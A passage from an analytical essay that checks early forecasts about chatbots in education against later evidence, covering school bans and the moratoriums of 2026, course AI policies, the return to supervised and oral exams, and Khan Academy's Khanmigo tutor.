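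The calculator comparison works less well as a description of what a chatbot does. Suppose a homework question asks which of two phone contracts is cheaper for a family. The student has to decide what to compare, set up the sums, do the arithmetic and explain the answer. A calculator does only the arithmetic, and the student has to know which numbers to enter. A chatbot can answer the whole question if the student pastes it in. For an essay, the closest equivalent to a calculator is a spellchecker, which also handles one step and leaves the rest to the writer. HigherEdJobs similarly objected that calculators, word processors and the internet changed how people taught and wrote but didn't replace thought, whereas chatbots threaten to.

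Teachers also had much longer to get used to calculators. If schools were banning them in the 1970s, it took until about 1990 for the main American association of maths teachers to publish standards on teaching with them. In *I'm a Math Teacher. Graphing Calculators Taught Me a Thing or Two*, Marvin (2023) remembers these standards from her training. The SAT, a widely used university admissions test, first allowed calculators in 1994. Over that period, what a basic calculator could do in a maths lesson barely changed. Chatbots changed so quickly that a teacher who designed a task in early 2023 around ChatGPT's inability to search the web would soon have needed a new one.

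Calculators are also separate objects that a teacher can see and collect before a test, whereas companies have built chatbots into products that schools already use. Google's Gemini, for example, can appear when pupils search the web on school laptops, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) judged that switching off generative AI across a whole district is very difficult and perhaps impossible.

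Schools may still be able to adapt to chatbots, but this evidence suggests that forecasters who relied on the calculator comparison should have expected a harder and less complete adjustment. Altman partly did when he called chatbots the more extreme case.

### An early verdict from April 2023

In April 2023, MIT Technology Review described the first calls for bans as a dumb reaction to very smart software and said that banning chatbots was "futile, possibly even counterproductive". It quoted David Smith, a professor of bioscience education at Sheffield Hallam University in Britain, who called the affair "a storm in a teacup". When he asked his students about ChatGPT, many had not heard of it.

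Smith's evidence was sound at the time but soon became outdated. His students' ignorance showed that the panic was early, but it did not show that the cause was minor. In a survey that the Walton Family Foundation commissioned in February 2023, a third of American students aged 12 to 17 had used ChatGPT, compared with more than half of teachers. Within three years, almost all British undergraduates were using generative AI for assessed work.

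The magazine's verdict on bans held up better. New York reversed its policy the following month, and for the next three years American schools generally moved towards allowing the technology. But the article also treated a ban as pointless because AI would be in the classroom "one way or another", which assumed that schools could not or would not keep it out. By September 2026, the country's two largest districts were again trying to keep it out.

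### Rules in university courses

Universities mostly let instructors decide whether students could use AI. In *How Instructors Regulate AI in College*, Chirikov (2026) used a language model to read 31,692 syllabi from 2021 to 2025 at a large public university in Texas. Many instructors wrote highly restrictive rules after ChatGPT's release, but by autumn 2025 these had eased in every group of disciplines except the arts and humanities (Times Higher Education, *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds*, 2026).

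The instructors' reasons changed as well. The share of course materials in which they treated academic integrity as the main issue with AI fell from 63 per cent in spring 2023 to 49 per cent in autumn 2025. Over the same period, the share in which they told students to acknowledge AI use rose from 1 to 29 per cent, and the share in which they described AI as a learning tool rose from almost none to only 11 per cent. These are probably shares of the syllabi that mention AI, since very few syllabi did so at the start of 2023. If so, the share of all courses that presented AI as a learning tool was below 11 per cent.

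Many instructors stopped writing one rule for the whole course and set rules for particular tasks.

| Task that the AI policy mentions | Share of those policies that forbid AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or revising | 79% |
| Reasoning and problem-solving | 65% |
| Coding and technical work | 20% |
| Editing or proofreading | 17% |

The percentages cover only policies that mention the task. An instructor who doesn't mind students drafting with a chatbot has little reason to mention it, so 79 per cent probably overstates the share of courses that forbid it. Even so, the large gap between drafting and proofreading fits the calculator comparison fairly well. Instructors let a chatbot do one limited step but objected when it did the part they wanted students to practise. Coding is an exception, since a chatbot can write a whole program. Perhaps instructors in technical subjects expect their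 students to program with AI at work.

This also suggests why arts and humanities courses did not relax their rules on AI. Assignments in history or philosophy consist mostly of drafting and reasoning, so an instructor who forbids AI for those tasks forbids it for nearly all of the coursework.

A second study, *From Caution to Adoption*, found a similar shift in more than 3,300 syllabi from five semesters at a small private university. During that time, the university required instructors to state for each assignment whether AI was prohibited, permitted or required. The share of courses that banned AI outright fell from 57 per cent in autumn 2023 to 23 per cent in autumn 2025, and the number that required it for some work grew more than fivefold. Having to choose a category for every assignment may have nudged instructors away from blanket bans, so the fall could be steeper there than at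 universities without this requirement.

Chirikov told Times Higher Education in February 2026 that "outright bans tend not to persist", possibly because they are hard to enforce. He also said that some instructors were adding assignments that use AI, and that some wanted students to use it throughout a course, including in exams. Both studies describe rules rather than behaviour, and each covers one institution, but the rules changed in the same direction at two very different kinds of university.

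### The bans of 2026

Schools seemed to be heading the same way until the spring of 2026. Chicago, Denver and Charlotte-Mecklenburg in North Carolina had all published guides to using AI in the previous 18 months, and Ohio had statewide rules, according to The Star's *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan* (2026). In March, the New York City Department of Education (2026) proposed a "traffic light" system that sorted uses of AI by risk. It put almost all student use in the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers.

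Many parents and teachers objected. Twenty-nine of the 51 city council members had signed a letter by June criticising the guidance for involving parents and teachers too little and neglecting the privacy of students' data, as GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reported. Kamar Samuels, by then the chancellor, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". On 2 September the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from age two to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

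The new policy is both wider and more carefully drawn than the block of 2023.

| New York City | January 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | The ChatGPT website | All software in which students use generative AI |
| Whom it affects | Anyone on school devices or networks | All pupils up to eighth grade, and most use by older students |
| Main exceptions | Schools that ask for access | Assistive technology, English learners, career courses, high-school pilots |
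| Teachers' own use | Only where the school has access | Allowed for planning, forbidden for grading |
| What happened next | Reversal in May 2023 | Recommendations due in April 2027 |

High-school students must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and when to use it. Up to 50,000 of them, about 5 per cent of the city's pupils, can also join one of five pilots, which deliberately limit AI use. In the maths pilot, a student uses an AI coach for 20 minutes a week, always in class. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* justified the caution partly by the risk that students would "bypass thinking they need to do themselves". Lyle had made a similar argument in January 2023.

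Los Angeles went further on the same day, barring all of its roughly 378,000 students from generative AI on district devices for the school year while a committee works on recommendations. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reported that the decision surprised even some district officials. Seattle, another of the districts that blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, announced that it would block Gemini and other generative AI tools for pupils of all ages from 9 November (Mills, 2026, *Seattle Schools AI Ban Covers K-5 After Safety Concerns*). *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that smaller districts in five states had taken similar steps and that about half the candidates for Chicago's school board had signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

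The campaigners worried about companies collecting children's data, young children talking to chatbots, and teenagers using chatbots as therapists. The calculator comparison gave nobody reason to anticipate these concerns. New York's policy forbids companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade.

Most American districts still have no ban, and some authorities are offering chatbots to schools. *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support* announced that the Utah State Board of Education would offer Google's chatbot to about 680,000 pupils and 28,000 educators from the 2026–27 school year, although each district can decide whether to take it up. Some districts restrict one product and promote another. Denver's chief information officer, Charles (2026), wrote in January that staff and students could use Gemini, the district's approved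 tool. The district was then considering whether to extend its block on ChatGPT to staff. A count of districts that "ban ChatGPT" would therefore overstate how many keep AI away from students.

Training for teachers has not kept up with either policy. According to Merod's *A summer of AI bans in schools* (2026), districts are still looking for ways to train staff and set limits, but education technology specialists told senators in June 2026 that federal resources for this were lacking. In Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026), one educator worried that teachers would lose their creativity and professional judgement with easy access to such tools. A colleague replied that nearly all of his students already had Gemini on their phones.

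### "Bans will not last"

A fair test of this prediction is whether the districts that blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 allowed students some use of generative AI by the end of 2025. New York and Los Angeles both did, and New York reversed its block in less than five months. On the first scoring date, the prediction was right about direction, size and speed. It was also largely right about universities, where blanket bans became less common, although many instructors in the arts and humanities kept strict rules.

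The verdict for schools is different at the second date. The 2023 bans did end, so the narrow prediction still stands. But people who called bans futile also implied that schools would learn not to try them again, and three of the best-known early adopters of bans have now imposed new ones. Altman's statement that "we won't want to go back" holds up worst, because thousands of parents and teachers did want to go back. The new bans may not last either, since New York's and Los Angeles's both run for one year. But unlike the first bans, they have organised supporters, and Mills Rodrigo expects those supporters to resist any attempt to lift them.

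The difficulty of enforcement is a weaker objection to the new policy than it was to the old one. A student with a phone can get round either, but if the aim is for 10-year-olds to write and argue without a chatbot during the school day, blocking chatbots on school devices can achieve much of that even if some of them use one at home.

### "AI will become a normal part of teaching"

AI use should count as "normal" only if more than half of courses ask or encourage students to use AI for learning. Chirikov's university was far from that by the end of 2025, when only 11 per cent of policies described AI as a learning tool. At the small private university, the number of courses requiring AI had grown fivefold, but from a low base, so they may still have been a minority. Change went in the predicted direction but fell well short of the predicted size. Altman's comparison also included changing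 what schools test, but grading weights at American universities had barely moved by autumn 2025.

The prediction looks much better if "part of teaching" includes preparation. More than half of the American schoolteachers in the Walton survey had tried ChatGPT within about three months of its release, and 10 per cent used it every day. Even New York's moratorium lets teachers plan lessons with AI. But Altman and Roose were answering fears about students, and schools had not blocked lesson planning.

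Altman's "faster than we think" is too vague to score because he didn't say what pace people expected. Three years is short compared with the roughly two decades it took for calculators to be allowed on the SAT, and the prediction could still come true. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed, since Utah was offering a chatbot to all its pupils while Los Angeles was taking chatbots away from its own.

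### "Augment, not replace"

Watkins was right about most students, since only a small minority of British undergraduates polled in December 2025 had ever put AI text directly into assessed work. If he meant that the typical student would use a chatbot as a helper, he deserves credit, especially because others were saying at the time that the essay was dead.

But he wrote more firmly that students "will come to" use the technology this way, which implies that fewer would use it to replace their own work once they got used to it. Instead, pasting in AI text became more common among British undergraduates. His prediction held up well on how common replacement would be, but poorly on whether it would rise or fall.

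Watkins also assumed that augmenting and replacing are easy to tell apart. A student who asks a chatbot for an outline, writes the paragraphs and then has it rewrite them has done some of the work at every stage. Most of the Texas policies that mention drafting or revising would forbid this, but most that mention editing would allow the rewriting if the instructor considered it proofreading.

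## Did universities return to supervised and oral exams?

An instructor can't tell who did the thinking in an essay that a student drafted with a chatbot. The obvious remedy is to watch students work, in a supervised or oral exam. Academics were discussing this within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, but they mostly gave advice and made few forecasts.

### What people forecast and what they urged

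*ChatGPT: The End of Online Exam Integrity?*, dated 20 December 2022, is by Teo Susnjak, a computer scientist at Massey University in New Zealand. He had ChatGPT invent a hard exam question in each of four subjects, answer it in 500 words and then criticise its own answer. The answers impressed him, but he was the only judge and could vouch for their accuracy only in machine learning. He concluded that a return to oral exams and exams supervised in person "could form part of the solution". This was a proposal, and his only forecast about how universities would behave pointed the other way, because he thought the move to online education was unlikely to reverse in the near future.

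Susnjak also suggested putting images into exam questions, because ChatGPT could read only text at the time, but warned that it was "only a matter of time" before models could handle images too. In June 2024, Susnjak and McIntosh reported that newer models could reason about images better than people had assumed, and put more emphasis on monitoring.

The firmest statement came from Matthew Brown of the Group of Eight, which represents Australia's leading research universities. *Australian universities to return to pen and paper exams* (2023), a Guardian article from 10 January reposted by AACRAO, an American association of registrars, quoted him as saying that the group's members had "revised how they will run assessments in 2023", with supervised exams and greater use of pen and paper. The Australian National University planned timed exams and more oral presentations, laboratory work and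 fieldwork. These were plans, but they had a date and can be checked. Brown also listed staff training, redesigned assessments and detection, so the plans were broader than the headline suggested.

Kate Devlin, by contrast, advised against formal timed exams in December. She told Times Higher Education that assessment could instead move towards "well-documented and reflective" work tailored to what students had learned in each module.

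A "return" would mean that, by the end of 2025, supervised work counted for at least as much of students' grades as it did before the pandemic moved exams online. An easier test is whether more than half of instructors had moved some graded work back under supervision.

### What each format can verify, and at what cost

A supervised written exam shows whether a student can answer the questions alone, provided staff check identities and keep devices out. Keeping devices out has become harder. *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, from the University of Sydney, lists smart glasses, rings and earpieces among the things supervisors must be able to restrict. Even a secure exam can't show whether a student can research a subject for three weeks or improve a weak draft.

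In an oral exam, the examiner can ask a student to explain a vague answer or apply an idea to a new case, which quickly exposes a memorised explanation. CQUniversity's *Why universities should return to oral exams*, an Australian article from 2023, described integrity in these exams as "100% assured". This is too strong, because a student in an online oral exam could read from a hidden screen, and students examined early can tell later ones what to expect.

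Oral exams have a reputation for being impossible in large courses. Examining 300 students for 15 minutes each would take one examiner 75 hours, or about two working weeks without breaks. At the University of Wyoming, Catherine Hartmann examines her religion students for 30 minutes each, according to VnExpress' *AI rise in classroom pushes professors back to old-style oral exams*. At that length, examining 300 students would take 150 hours.

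Marking 300 essays at 15 minutes each takes a lecturer 75 hours, the same as holding 300 oral exams of 15 minutes, which leave no scripts to mark afterwards. Oral exams are difficult mainly because examiners can't spread the hours over several weeks of evenings, as they can with marking. Ten assistants could finish the exams in 7.5 hours each, but they would have to ask equally hard questions and judge the answers by the same standard.

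A short check on take-home work takes less staff time. Harvard's Bok Center's *Guidance by Assessment Type* suggests that students hand in a problem set and then spend a few minutes in class explaining a step of their own solution on paper. The table compares these options for 300 students, assuming 15 minutes to mark a main piece of work, 3 minutes to mark a follow-up, and one invigilator for every 50 students.

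| Format | Hard to verify | Staff hours | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour written exam | Research and revision | 87 (12 invigilating, 75 marking) | Slow writers, students with some disabilities |
| 15-minute oral exam | Sustained written argument | 75 | Anxious students, second-language speakers |
| Online exam with monitoring software | Help outside the camera's view | 75, plus checking alerts | Students with poor connections or no private room |
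| Take-home work with a paper follow-up | Who did the parts not asked about | 90 | Students who freeze in short tests |

Universities can give some students extra time or a separate room, but this needs more staff and space. Oral exams also rule out anonymous marking, so a student's accent or nerves may affect the grade. Susnjak cited research on monitoring software in which students found compulsory cameras stressful and intrusive, and noted that international students had struggled with slow connections.

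### Blue books and proctors

The best-known sign of a return to exams in the United States is the blue book, a stapled booklet for handwritten exam answers. Fortune (2023) quoted a computer science lecturer at St. John's University in New York who had heard humanities colleagues say, "It's back to the blue books". She planned to make paper exams count for more in her introductory courses that autumn.

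Gizmodo's *AI cheating is so out of hand in America's schools* repeated Wall Street Journal figures showing that blue book sales in the 2024–25 school year rose by more than 30 per cent at Texas A&M University and nearly 50 per cent at the University of Florida. At the University of California, Berkeley, they rose by 80 per cent over two years. By November 2025, professors at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had replaced take-home papers and online finals with handwritten exams in class, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Blue books are back* (2025).

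These percentages start from a low base, because sales had dipped when the pandemic moved exams online, as NDTV's *To prevent AI cheating, blue books are making a comeback in US* pointed out. If a campus shop's sales had halved, a rise of 80 per cent would bring them only to 90 per cent of the old level. KQED's *Taking Exams in Blue Books?* illustrates the delayed recovery with Jason Coupet of Georgia State University, who used blue books before the pandemic. His exams stayed online after students came back to campus, until generative AI prompted him and his colleagues to reconsider.

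Sales are also a poor measure of how many courses changed, because a few large courses can produce a boom in sales. The Cavalier Daily (2026) reported that blue books were spreading at the University of Virginia, especially in larger lectures. A lecture course of 300 students with two exams uses 600 booklets, as many as 15 seminars of 20 students with two exams each.

Stanford was one of two famous universities that changed their rules on exam supervision in 2026. It had historically not allowed proctoring, the American term for invigilation, and expected students to report one another for cheating. On 23 April its Faculty Senate voted unanimously to permit proctoring for in-person exams, after a pilot that began in 2024. The working group behind the proposal deliberately left the choice to instructors (Stanford University, *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy*,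 2026). Instructors across the university have been allowed to use proctoring since 1 September.

*After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reported that Princeton's faculty voted on 11 May, with one member opposed, to supervise all in-class exams from 1 July. Students had sat them unsupervised since 1893 under an honour code. According to the proposal, AI made cheating easier, and small devices made it harder for other students to see. A Princeton professor quoted in AACRAO's *Princeton introduces proctoring, changing century-old honor code* said much of the demand for proctoring came from students who thought there was too much cheating. But in a survey of 806 students that Bonette cites, only 50.1 per cent favoured proctoring and 44.9 per cent opposed it.

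Both decisions increase supervision of exams that already took place in person, and neither moves any work from home into the classroom. The only change is that staff may, or must, stay in the room.

Stanford's introductory computing courses are a better example of a shift away from homework. The Stanford Daily's *A new wave of education* (2026) reported in March that in one of them, CS106B, teaching assistants had begun meeting students individually to test their understanding of the material. In-person exams now count for more and take-home assignments for less, and the department plans to extend the meetings to other courses. Chris Gregg, who teaches computer science there, said, "I can't trust anything that happens outside my eyeballs". More advanced project courses explicitly allow AI.

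### How common was the change?

National surveys show a much smaller shift than these cases suggest. The 2026 edition of *Time for Class*, an annual American study by the consultancy Tyton Partners, covered more than 1,500 instructors, according to D2L's *Five findings from the 2026 Time for Class report that surprised us* (2026). D2L collaborated on the study and sells learning software to universities. Its *How Faculty Respond to AI in Assessment Is Defining Student Outcomes* reports that 23 per cent of the instructors had gone back to in-class or proctored formats, 24 per cent were redesigning their assessments around AI, and 54 per cent had not significantly changed their approach.

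The 23 per cent figure for supervision may be slightly too low. Every Learner Everywhere, a network that promotes digital teaching, counts oral follow-ups and project defences as AI-integrated assessment, so some of those who redesigned their assessments probably also test students in person. But the total share using supervision can't have exceeded 47 per cent.

Of the instructors who chose redesign, 54 per cent reported problems with cheating, against 66 per cent of those who went back to supervised formats. D2L presents redesign as the more successful choice partly because of this difference. But instructors who have caught more students cheating have more reason to bring back exams, so the difference doesn't show that redesign reduces cheating.

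Grade weights changed even less than practices did. An instructor can move an exam from laptops to paper without making it count for more. Light found that the weight of exams stayed roughly stable and that unsupervised exams declined only modestly. At the research universities in his sample, the combined weight of exams, participation and presentations rose slightly after ChatGPT's release but remained far below its pre-pandemic level.

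British students reported more change. In December 2025, 65 per cent of undergraduates said assessment had changed significantly in response to AI, according to Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now “near universal” amongst students*. The figure doesn't show whether they meant more exams, more work with AI or stricter rules. Most students on three-year degrees had started after ChatGPT came out, so they had no earlier university assessments to compare with.

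The 65 per cent could also occur if only a minority of modules had changed. Suppose a quarter of all modules had changed, spread at random, and each student took four. About 32 per cent of students (0.75⁴) would have taken only unchanged modules, and the other 68 per cent would have taken at least one that had changed.

Computing probably changed more than most subjects. The Decoder's *The AI coding tutor paradox grows* describes a survey of more than 700 computing educators in 49 countries, 68 per cent of whom had changed how they test students. They reported more proctored exams, oral exams and sessions in which students defend their code, but also more projects. Educators who answer such a survey may be more interested in AI than their colleagues.

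### Australia's slower reform

Australian regulators and universities have gone furthest in planning supervision across whole degrees. The country's higher education regulator, TEQSA, collected action plans on AI from every provider in July 2024. In September 2025, TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* advised that detecting AI use with certainty was "all but impossible" and set out three ways to secure degrees instead.

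A university can put at least one secure task in every unit (the Australian term for a single course) and require students to complete it satisfactorily to pass. This is quick to introduce and leaves lecturers in control, but every lecturer must run a secure assessment. A university can instead test students securely at chosen points across the whole degree, so a degree of 24 units might need only eight or ten secure tasks. But lecturers would have to coordinate, some would resist losing control of their units, and students would find it harder to switch programmes. A third option is to combine the two approaches.

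None of this is a call to return to exam halls. Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia* highlighted the regulator's warning that timed, invigilated tests "reduce assessment variety and authenticity".

The University of Sydney, a Group of Eight member, sorts every assessment into one of two types. Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, and the examiner decides whether students may use AI. They include clinical placements and questions after a presentation as well as exams. In open assessments, the university does not let staff ban or restrict AI, because they couldn't enforce the rule. It recommends planning secure assessments across whole degrees, since supervision is expensive, inconvenient and intrusive.

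In 2024, Sydney's students faced about 30,000 different assessments, of which around 1,900 were formal exams and 460 were supervised tests during the semester, together about 8 per cent. That share understates the role of supervised assessment, because a written exam is worth between 30 and 60 per cent of a unit's mark and the old categories did not identify other supervised work. The university publishes no matching figure for 2022, so we can't tell whether exams became more common after the Group of Eight's announcement.

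Brown had spoken of revised assessments for 2023, but Sydney's new categories entered its course system for the second semester of 2025, and the redesign of assessments is planned for 2026, according to a university timeline. The University of New England introduced a similar division in its first trimester of 2026. From 1 January 2027, UNSW, another Group of Eight member, will require at least one secure assessment for each learning outcome of a degree, and it will add rules on planning across whole programmes a year later (UNSW, 2026).

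### Why it took so long

A forecaster in December 2022 could have anticipated most of the delay. Oral exams took just as long per student then, and universities were already short of large rooms and separate spaces for students who need adjustments. Lecturers raised these same problems when Stanford's senate discussed proctoring, and Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, who helped lead the working group, called it "a huge ask on faculty right now". The university is considering evening sittings for some large exams.

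Online programmes were an equally visible obstacle, because students who live far from campus can't easily sit an exam there. Anyone who expected universities to bring all exams back into halls had to explain what would happen to these students. Susnjak allowed for this in the forecast.

The rules for approving proctoring were also public. Before the pilot began at Stanford, a mathematician there had proposed a motion to allow proctoring. The final version went through the working group, a conduct board and two student bodies before it reached the Faculty Senate. Universities that had kept an honour code for generations were unlikely to drop it within a year or two.

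It was clear in 2022 that nobody knew what chatbots would soon be able to do, but it was harder to predict how long this uncertainty would discourage instructors from acting. Waiting was often sensible. For example, an instructor who had followed Susnjak's suggestion and rewritten an online exam around images would have had to start again within about 18 months.

Detection software probably added to the delay, since a university that trusts a detector has less reason to replace take-home essays. In May 2025, The Spinoff's *Why AI is forcing universities to rethink the way they run exams* reported that Massey, where Susnjak worked, had relied heavily on Turnitin's detector for work done at home. Several Australian universities reformed their assessments at about the same time as they gave up their detectors, timing that few people in 2022 could have predicted.

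### Scoring the return, and the redesign

Universities did move back toward supervised assessment, as forecast, but by the end of 2025 the shift was smaller than predicted on both measures. Supervised work in Light's sample had not regained its pre-pandemic weight, and even in the 2026 survey, fewer than half of American instructors had moved graded work back under supervision. The shift was also slower than predicted if "return" meant within a year or two. Individual lecturers acted in 2023, but most decisions that bind whole universities date from 2025 or later.

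By late 2026 the forecast looks more accurate, because Princeton now supervises every in-class exam and UNSW's rules are about to take effect. Its main error may have been expecting the change too soon. But no survey here suggests that oral exams have become common, and eWeek's *Colleges Turn to Oral and Handwritten Exams as AI Disrupts Assessments* found that even their supporters see them as one part of a mix of assessments.

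The Group of Eight was right about the direction of change, but the documented changes at Sydney and UNSW came two to five years after the date it announced. Susnjak's proposal can't be scored. He was largely right that the shift to online education would not soon reverse, and his forecast about images was also right.

Devlin was giving advice rather than making a prediction, but some academics have since made the kind of redesign she hoped for. The Williams Record, the student newspaper at Williams College in Massachusetts, described a political scientist who replaced a midterm paper in autumn 2023 with a task in which students have ChatGPT write the paper and then criticise the result themselves. An economist at the same college now sets exams in pairs, one on paper in the classroom and one at home with any resource allowed, including AI.

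Nationally, roughly a quarter of instructors redesigned assessments in this way, about the same share as returned to supervision. No survey measures how many set the personal, reflective work that Devlin described. Such work has also become easier to fake, because a student can give a chatbot the module's notes and ask for a reflection. Most American universities avoided the wholesale return to timed exams that she warned against, but largely because more than half of instructors kept assessing students much as before.

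## Did every student get an AI tutor?

Most early predictions about chatbots in education concerned graded work, but some people expected the same software to teach. Mike Sharples, whose GPT-3 essay on learning styles became Marche's main example, raised both possibilities in a London School of Economics post (LSE, 2022) almost six months before ChatGPT's release. He wrote that AI writing software could become a gift for cheats, "a powerful teaching assistant, or a tool for creativity".

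The two best-known forecasts of an AI tutor came in 2023 from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and from Sal Khan, whose nonprofit Khan Academy offers free online lessons and exercises. Both date from after ChatGPT's first weeks, but they are worth including because they are unusually specific about what AI would do for students. Neither man was neutral, since Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and Khan was promoting his own tutor.

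### What Gates and Khan predicted

At a conference in San Diego in April 2023, Gates said AI would reach the ability "to be as good a tutor as any human ever could", but he gave no date and admitted that no such tutor existed yet. Later in the conversation he made a weaker claim, that within 18 months AI would come in as a teacher's aide, give feedback on writing and then improve what software could do in maths. He has become known for a stronger prediction, that AI would be as good a tutor as any human within 18 months, by October 2024. Benjamin Riley, a critic of AI in schools, attributed it to him in Education Next's *Generative AI in Education* (2024), but the transcript that Gates published of the talk contains no such sentence.

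Reports from that spring separated the two claims. GeekWire wrote that AI would "eventually" match human tutors, and The PIE News' *It's really about the blend* (2023) applied the 18-month deadline only to the teacher's aide. People probably attached the deadline to the bolder claim as they retold it, much as they left Marche's ten years out of the story about the college essay.

In his 2023 TED talk, Khan predicted that AI would bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by "giving every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor", according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a Chalkbeat story. He said we were "at the cusp" but named no year. His 2024 book repeated the forecast, and Bailey endorsed it in *AI Tutors*. By November 2024, Khan was allowing five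 or ten years for AI to come close to a human tutor's support, according to Edutopia's *How AI Will Impact the Future of Teaching* (2024).

### Bloom's two sigma

Khan based his expectations on a 1984 paper by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Bloom reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations higher than the average pupil in an ordinary class. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. In an exam with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, tutoring would lift an average pupil from 60 to 84, ahead of about 98 per cent of pupils without a tutor.

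In NEPC's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, Audrey Watters, who writes about the history of educational technology, calls Bloom's result "utterly un-replicated". It came from experiments by two of his doctoral students, which lasted about three weeks and tested pupils on exactly what they had just learned. The tutored pupils also took regular quizzes and corrected their mistakes before moving on. A third group did the same in a class of normal size and gained about one standard deviation without a tutor, so up to half of the tutored pupils' gain may have come from the quizzes and corrections.

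Later trials mostly ran longer, used broader tests and relied on tutors ordinary schools could hire. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan pooled 96 randomised trials of tutoring in 2020 and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. With that gain, the average pupil in the same exam would score a little over 64 instead of 60, ahead of about 64 per cent of untutored pupils. That is a large effect for a school programme. An AI tutor that matched it would be valuable, but it would not take average pupils to the top of the class.

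### Khanmigo's users

OpenAI's leaders approached Khan in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's public release, and gave Khan Academy early access to GPT-4. In *Can an AI-Powered Tutor Produce Meaningful Results?* (Hess, 2025), Kristen DiCerbo, the organisation's chief learning officer, recalled that a few sentences of plain English were enough to change the model's behaviour. When told to act as a Socratic tutor, it stopped giving answers and asked questions that led the student towards them. Khan Academy launched its tutor, Khanmigo, in March 2023.

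More people could use Khanmigo than Khan first expected. He had thought it might reach 100,000 users by 2025, and it reached 1.4 million, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Khan Academy Founder/CEO on Salman Khan on Classrooms in 20 years*. DiCerbo's narrower count, of students and teachers in partner school districts, rose from about 68,000 in 2023–24 to more than 700,000 in 2024–25. Khan's later forecasts were higher. Computer History Museum's *Sal Khan on AI + Education* mentions 450,000 people in a pilot and 1.1 million expected for the next school year. After the 2024–25 school year, Khan told the American superintendents' association that he expected a million (AASA's *A Conversation with Sal Khan*). McGraw Prize's *Sal Khan* put the number of students at nearly a million in 2026.

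Dan Meyer, a former maths teacher, saw the record as one of decline. He wrote in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors* that Khan Academy had predicted "a million or two million" users in a year, then lowered the forecast to 500,000 to one million a month later. Even the lower range was at least five times Khan's original guess, and the 2024–25 figure of 700,000 falls within it, so these numbers don't show that sign-ups failed. Meyer also has an interest of his own, as Hess (2026), in *Why AI Hasn’t Transformed Math Instruction (and Probably Won’t)*, introduces him as a vice president at Amplify, which supplies schools with curricula and classroom technology.

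He has a stronger case that the access figures don't measure use. A district can give every pupil an account, but most may never open it. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, from spring 2026, reports that only around 15 per cent of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. If nearly a million had access, about 150,000 were using it. The same post gives an average of 269,000 interactions on weekdays that school year. Even if all of them came from students, that would be about one interaction every four school days for each student with access.

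Price does not explain the low use, because someone else often paid. Meyer lists a foundation's $2 million commitment for licences in Palm Beach County, state funding in Indiana, and Microsoft's sponsorship of licences for teachers in 49 countries.

Meyer also reports that Khan expected AI tools to cut "90% of teachers' admin tasks" by the end of 2024, and that a year later he moved the date to 2034. If Meyer quotes him correctly, Khan effectively conceded that his first date was far too early, and nobody can check the second for years.

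### "A non-event"

In April 2026 Khan told Chalkbeat that "for a lot of students, it was a non-event" and that they "just didn't use it much". He compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which he said most would not do. DiCerbo said she had not yet seen a revolution in education, and that students "aren't great at asking questions well".

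At Hobart High School in Indiana, which 60 Minutes had filmed as an early adopter, the geometry teacher Kristen Musall liked Khanmigo's encouraging tone, but her students found the tutor frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and still would not give them the answer. She no longer uses it in class. Her superintendent, Peggy Buffington, was more positive and said students had become much better at asking Khanmigo questions. Musall had noticed more enthusiasm among administrators than teachers.

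Khan objected when people took his remarks to mean that AI tutoring had failed. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he wrote that he had said only that the first version had not changed learning as much as many had hoped. He had already told Chalkbeat that he saw AI as "part of the solution" and that the biggest lever was "investing in the human systems". He also claimed in his reply that Khanmigo behaved like a human tutor for the students who engaged with it, but gave no figures for how much they learned. He did cite higher maths scores in Newark's schools, but those were for pupils who used Khan Academy, so they can't show what the chatbot added to the exercises.

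Khan Academy has since built Khanmigo into its practice problems, where it offers help without being asked. Watters saw this as forcing an unwanted product on children. It could equally be a sensible way to help pupils who don't know when they need it, and should be judged by whether they learn more.

So far the published evidence comes from product tests. Khan Academy ran about 20 of them between October 2025 and April 2026, covering more than 15 million tutoring conversations. The main measure of learning was whether a student solved the next problem on the same skill without help in the same session. Giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent answers raised the share of students who did so by 3.4 per cent. Having it offer a short review of skills the student had not yet mastered raised the share by 2.7 per cent. If 60 students in 100 had solved the next problem before, the larger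 gain would bring the number to about 62 if the figure means per cent, or 63 if it means percentage points.

The post sums this up as a six-point improvement, apparently by adding the two results, although the separate gains may overlap. Khan Academy adopts a change when the estimated chance of improvement exceeds 95 per cent, so among 20 tests one useless change could easily pass by luck. More importantly, every test compared a new version of Khanmigo with the existing one, so the tests can show whether the tutor got better but not whether students learn more with it than without it.

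### Trials in which AI tutoring worked

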